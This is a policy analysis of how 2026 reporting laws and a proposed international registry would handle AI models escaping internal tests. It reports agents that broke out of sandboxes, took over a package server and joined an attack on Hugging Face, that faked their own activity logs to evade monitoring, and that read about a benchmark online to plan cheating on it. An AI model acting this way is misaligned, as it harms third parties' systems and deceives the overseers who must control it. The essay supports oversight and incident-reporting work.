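Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models", whereas METR had estimated acceleration that had already happened. The filing doesn't establish that METR changed Anthropic's mind. METR can publish a disagreement, but the company decides whether its own threshold has been met.

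### Anthropic's bill

Anthropic was also trying to influence the law. On 16 October, three days after the scientists' letter, Politico published a confidential draft AI bill. The company had already been circulating it in Congress, so it was not a response to the letter either.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), in The Next Web, reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They objected that evaluators would not need a licence, that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the draft would override some state laws.

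The court requirement would do little about containment failures. None of the summer's break-ins was a catastrophe, and in June a government lawyer would have struggled to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. In most cases, nobody outside the company or the testing firm knew anything was wrong. Blocking a model is also a poor way to deal with a test machine that someone has left connected to the internet.

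The requirement is defensible, though. After its troubles with export controls and the Defense Department that year, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge to check an official's power to switch off its products. Other companies and their customers might want the same protection.

The lack of licensing for evaluators is harder to defend, because a developer may be able to choose one that is inexperienced or eager for repeat business. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stricter, so it is odd that the company would ask less of everyone else.

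Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The wording matters because California's SB 53 makes developers' published safety frameworks enforceable. A federal law that overrode SB 53 without an equivalent would turn those frameworks back into purely voluntary commitments.

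## What would independent oversight of containment look like, and who could provide it?

By early December 2026, no government appears to have taken up the scientists' proposal for an international body. No law in force clearly required a company to tell anyone that a model had escaped during an internal test and broken into someone else's server, unless the damage was severe. Oversight that could have caught the summer's failures sooner would need a reporting duty that applies as soon as a model escapes, and someone outside the company with the right to read the records.

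### What the scientists left open

In *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, the scientists gave the body two jobs, standardising good practice and recording containment failures. They gave it no power to inspect or punish companies and set no deadline for publishing reports. They also left three larger questions open:

- Would a treaty oblige countries to make their companies report, or would the body depend on national laws and goodwill?
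- Would its members be governments, companies, scientists or a mixture? People from the companies know the systems best but also have the most to hide.
- Who would pay? A levy on developers needs a law behind it, and governments can withdraw a grant in a bad year.

The legal basis matters most, because a duty to report has no force unless some authority can act against a company that ignores it. The letter is too short to settle these questions, and a more detailed one might have attracted fewer signatures.

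### Why a standards body is not yet a regulator

A standards body writes down how to do something well, and a regulator can make people do it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes standards on subjects such as information security, but a company can ignore them unless a law or contract requires it to comply.

An international body can set standards that national authorities enforce. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency created by a 1944 treaty, sets worldwide standards for flying, but it cannot ground planes; national authorities do that. Member countries have agreed to match their rules to the standards or declare where they differ, and the agency audits how well they do this. The scientists' body could write containment standards in the same way, but it would need national authorities to enforce them.

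The EU's AI Act has a code of practice that developers can sign. Regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the European Commission added an international containment standard to the code, the standard would gain some legal force without a new treaty.

Speed would be a problem. ISO usually takes about three years to produce a standard, but the best models took eight months to go from sometimes beating an easy test network to reliably beating a hard one. The body would have to publish provisional guidance and revise it often.

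### What existing law requires

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased, cyber-capable model. The model gets out and breaks into another company's server, but nobody is hurt and the damage is modest. Reporting rules depend on where the developer does business, and in most places it probably would not have to report this.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's *Code of Practice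 for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio as chair of one of the groups that drafted the code's safety chapter.

The Act leaves a gap here because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* also notes this exception. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its use, but a company would have a good argument for staying silent. The exclusion is weaker for models already on sale, which developers continue to test.

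The other gap is the definition of a serious incident, which depends on results such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of infrastructure. Copying a few private repositories might not qualify, even though the code's five-day deadline suggests that its drafters had cyberattacks in mind.

California's SB 53 has no exclusion for unreleased models. Under the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are at imminent risk, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, so the researchers who found stray OpenAI agents on public wikis could have filed one.

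The difficulty is again the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the incident also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

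New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. They will normally have 72 hours to report, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The department is a sensible choice because it already takes cyber incident reports from banks and insurers. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a victim cannot sue under it.

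No law requires companies to report to the British and American testing institutes, but the institutes' access has been useful. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a repost of an OpenAI announcement, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attack using the flaws worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute found seven general ways around the same product's safeguards, and OpenAI patched them all before release, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

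Those tests covered a product that OpenAI was about to sell. Neither institute would learn of an escape inside a company unless the company told it. The White House's voluntary framework has the same limit. It lets the government review a model's hacking ability for up to 30 days before release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*, but many of the summer's incidents happened before any such review would have started.

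| Regime | Must a developer report an escape during an internal test, before release? | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientists' proposed registry | Yes, if it counts as a security incident | The international body | No deadline given |
| EU AI Act and code | Probably not, if the model is unreleased and the harm modest | The AI Office | Without undue delay; five days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach |
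| California's SB 53 | Only after severe harm, or deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same test as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk |
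| UK AI Security Institute | No legal duty | – | – |
| US CAISI | No legal duty | – | – |

### The Hugging Face break-in under the proposed registry

OpenAI's July incident is the best documented, so it makes a good test. Suppose the registry had existed since the spring and gave companies 72 hours to report, a deadline assumed here because the scientists did not set one.

1. In late May, an OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The messages seem to have started when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed and it tried to ask other models for it, as the Center for AI Safety recounts. OpenAI could argue that this is not yet a "security incident", the scientists' trigger for a report. If it accepts that it is, it files a short report within three days.
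2. In early June, the body logs the report and asks which server the agent used. It also sends other developers a confidential warning. Anthropic found three break-ins within a day of starting to look in July, so a warning in June might have led it to the earliest of them about seven weeks sooner.
3. OpenAI files updates after the alert of 27 June and after agents take control of the package server on 4 July. The body has no power to stop the tests, but its staff can ask why OpenAI plans to restart them. Somebody at the company then has to write down an answer.
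4. On 16 July, Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party. The body already knows that OpenAI has had agents on the loose and can suggest a connection. OpenAI made the connection by itself on 20 July, so this would have saved a few days at most.
5. Once the maker of the package server has fixed the flaw, the body publishes the report. OpenAI in fact described the agents' earlier activity at a security conference on 5 August and released its full report three weeks later. The registry would hardly have been faster, but publication would no longer have depended on OpenAI's willingness.

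Nearly all the benefit comes from the first three steps, when nobody outside OpenAI is known to have suffered serious harm. A registry that started with the break-in at Hugging Face would have changed little in this case. It would have made more difference to the three Google incidents, which Google kept quiet about for seven weeks.

The scientists would therefore need to say clearly that an escape counts even if it does no damage. That rule could produce many reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about a similar American bill, argues that no networked environment is ever completely secure. A sensible threshold for an individual report might be a model reaching a machine outside its permitted environment. Attempts that the sandbox blocked could go into a yearly total.

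### The same incident under California law

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed in July whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the break-in and concluded that it arguably did not. Nobody died and no catastrophe occurred, so only the deception category could apply, and they found each part of that category uncertain. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide this.

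That part of the case became stronger in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a fairly clear example of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The law excludes tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability and did not ask the agents to deceive it.

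It is harder to say whether the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a reasonable official could have decided either way. The damage was far below $1 billion, but the legal test is what the incident demonstrated about future risk, and about 700 agents had joined an attack on a real company with no human directing them.

Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August, about two weeks before the METR report, that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is fair, but this was the first known case of its kind, and the state learns little from a reporting law that misses it.

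Reporting would not have achieved much anyway. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send the state the incident's date, a short description, why it qualified, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI had already published about as much on 21 July. The report would have been exempt from public-records requests, although the state could have passed it to legislators or the federal government. The public would have had to wait for an annual summary, starting in 2027, that combines incidents and omits company names.

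### What aviation can and cannot teach

American aircraft operators have to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident or certain other events, such as a flight control failure or a fire in the air, even if everyone lands safely. Because the rule lists these events, operators don't have to judge first whether one revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena make the same point about AI, arguing that a law should not require a company to know how serious an event was before reporting it, since the purpose of the report is to find that out.

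The NTSB can investigate and recommend changes, but fining airlines and rewriting rules is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration. This separation helps because investigators sometimes find that the regulator was at fault. A body that both wrote containment standards and investigated failures would sometimes have to judge its own standards.

Aviation also protects people who come forward. NASA runs a confidential reporting programme in which staff remove names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The Commission has taken a small step in this direction. It has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm doubts that this will hold in practice.

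But a plane crash is hard to hide, and airliners have to carry flight recorders. An escaped model may leave traces only in the developer's own logs, as happened in Anthropic's January incident. A registry would therefore need inspectors who could check test records at random. Otherwise, most of its reports would come from honest companies with good monitoring.

Anonymity is also much harder. Thousands of pilots file reports, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a reader could often guess which one had the incident. Individual employees could still report confidentially, which might be more useful, because engineers know about warnings that never reach the people who write official reports.

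### Other proposals

Calls for outside scrutiny predate the scientists' letter. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quoted Representative Greg Casar calling for compulsory safety testing, "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" and international cooperation.

On 30 July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked President Trump to open an investigation, with help from independent auditors, into the Hugging Face break-in. They wanted the investigators to determine how it happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another. Fifteen people signed, most of them from advocacy and research groups. They praised OpenAI for reporting the incident "diligently", though they might have been less generous a month later, when the earlier warnings came out.

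Unlike an investigation, which covers one event, a registry keeps recording new ones. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, noted that Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on the day the groups sent their letter. The investigation the groups had requested would have been too narrow within hours.

The request was still a good one, because the outside investigation had serious limits. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. A government investigator with subpoena power would not have had to accept those terms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the incident, which could cover some of what the researchers left out.

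Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has made the proposal closest to the body the scientists requested. About two weeks before the letter, he suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing, evaluation and the release of models, and would include incident reporting, according to BetaKit. Its power over releases would make it much stronger than anything the scientists requested.

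The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. If Solomon's board follows that model, it would be easier to set up but weaker than it sounds. The Financial Stability Board has no treaty behind it and cannot bind its members. It relies on finance ministries, central banks and regulators to reach agreement and then change their own rules. Few countries have an AI regulator that could do the same.

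The United States and China have discussed a more limited arrangement. After a September summit, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model broke into a Chinese ministry, as one got into an Australian government portal in June, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by Washington. But a government can only warn another about an escape it knows about, so the channel would work best if companies had to report to their own governments first.

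Members of Congress have written bills that would create such a duty. One is the Frontier Act, which Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026) dates to 23 July. It would treat loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no harm resulted. *Congress moves at tech pace*, whose author is not a lawyer, interprets this as covering any escape from a test sandbox, with a report due in 72 hours. If that is right, the bill would achieve most of what the scientists wanted from compulsory reporting, at least for American companies.

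A June draft of another bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would also cover some near misses. A company would have to report an event if only luck, or something else unrelated to its safeguards, had prevented serious harm to national security or public safety. According to PYMNTS, Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the bill, thought a separate reporting bill could attract support from both parties and move faster than a broad AI law. He is probably right, because Congress can require reporting without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

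### Objections

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act suffices. Her case is stronger than the gaps in the reporting rules make it seem. The Act covers American companies that sell in Europe, and the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $10 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

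But the power to fine these developers started only on 2 August 2026, after most of the summer's break-ins, so nobody knows yet how firmly the Commission will use it. The exclusion for testing before release also weakens the Act where it would need to be strong. Virkkunen could answer much of the scientists' criticism by saying publicly that the reporting duty covers escapes during internal tests. If the Commission's lawyers think the text does not allow that reading, the Act is not sufficient.

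President Trump's objection is broader. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His administration has worried that rules would slow American companies in their race with China. That is a serious argument against requiring a licence for each model, but a much weaker one against incident reporting, because a two-page report delays a company very little and gives the government information it would want anyway. Trump's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents, so the remaining disagreement is largely about whether the law should require it.

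Publishing reports could also help criminals exploit a flaw, such as one in a widely used package server, before users have installed a fix. Security researchers often delay publication for 90 days. A registry could do so too, with a fixed maximum so that a company cannot postpone publication forever. It could also leave the working details of attacks out of its files, because a database of ways to escape from AI companies would be an obvious target for hackers.

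Models would also read the reports, which is a less familiar danger. OpenAI's agents had read about ExploitGym online and used what they learned to plan their cheating. Detailed public accounts of escapes could also end up in later models' training data. This is a reason to be careful with technical detail, but a report can still disclose that a company ignored three warnings without explaining how to break into its server.

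Expertise is also scarce. Arnold and Llerena point out that states often lack the resources and skills to handle AI risks to national security, and the companies pay far more than any public body could. The NTSB partly solves this problem by letting manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to its investigations, while its own staff write the findings. A body investigating AI incidents could borrow specialists the same way, preferably from both the developer and its rivals. Recording and comparing reports also takes fewer specialists than testing frontier models. In November, the California governor's office counted "dozens" of recent escapes, which a small team could handle.

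Some countries would stay out of an AI registry. Almost every country belongs to the aviation agency, partly because its airlines want to fly abroad, but a government that wants to develop AI in secret has no equally strong reason to join a registry. An agreement without China would miss some of the most capable developers, and nobody could make the anonymous users of an open model report anything.

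Even so, all four developers whose break-ins prompted the letter are American, so a single American law could have covered them. The registry could start with a few countries and share its findings. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act already allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that sign suitable agreements.

An existing organisation could also host it. The European Commission (2025), in draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, pointed to the incident monitor and common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The monitor draws mainly on news reports, so it would have missed any break-in that no journalist knew about. But a new body could use the common framework instead of inventing its own forms.

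### What governments had done by December

No government is known to have formally answered the letter. California has moved most clearly in the direction the letter urges, though it started before the letter appeared. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order revived parts of SB 1047, a tougher bill he vetoed in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

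OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change is welcome, though a company that expects regulation anyway has a good reason to help write the rules.

On 18 November, California published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also proposed wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems, and another law that sets up a public register of AI auditors.

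These proposals go further than the letter in some ways. The scientists didn't ask for a shutdown power or for testing throughout a model's development. Gillian Hadfield, who signed the letter, advised on California's report, but the governor's announcement does not mention the letter. The letter and the announcement were probably both responses to that summer's incidents.

The recommendations still have to become law. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on SB 53 that Ziosi helped write, also concluded in November that California needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. It noted that SB 53 had already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so a better definition in California might spread.

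On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the new rules before legislators passed them. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). The decision will probably fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "full incident reporting" and independent verification into law. Becerra has not said whether companies would have to report an escape that hurt nobody.
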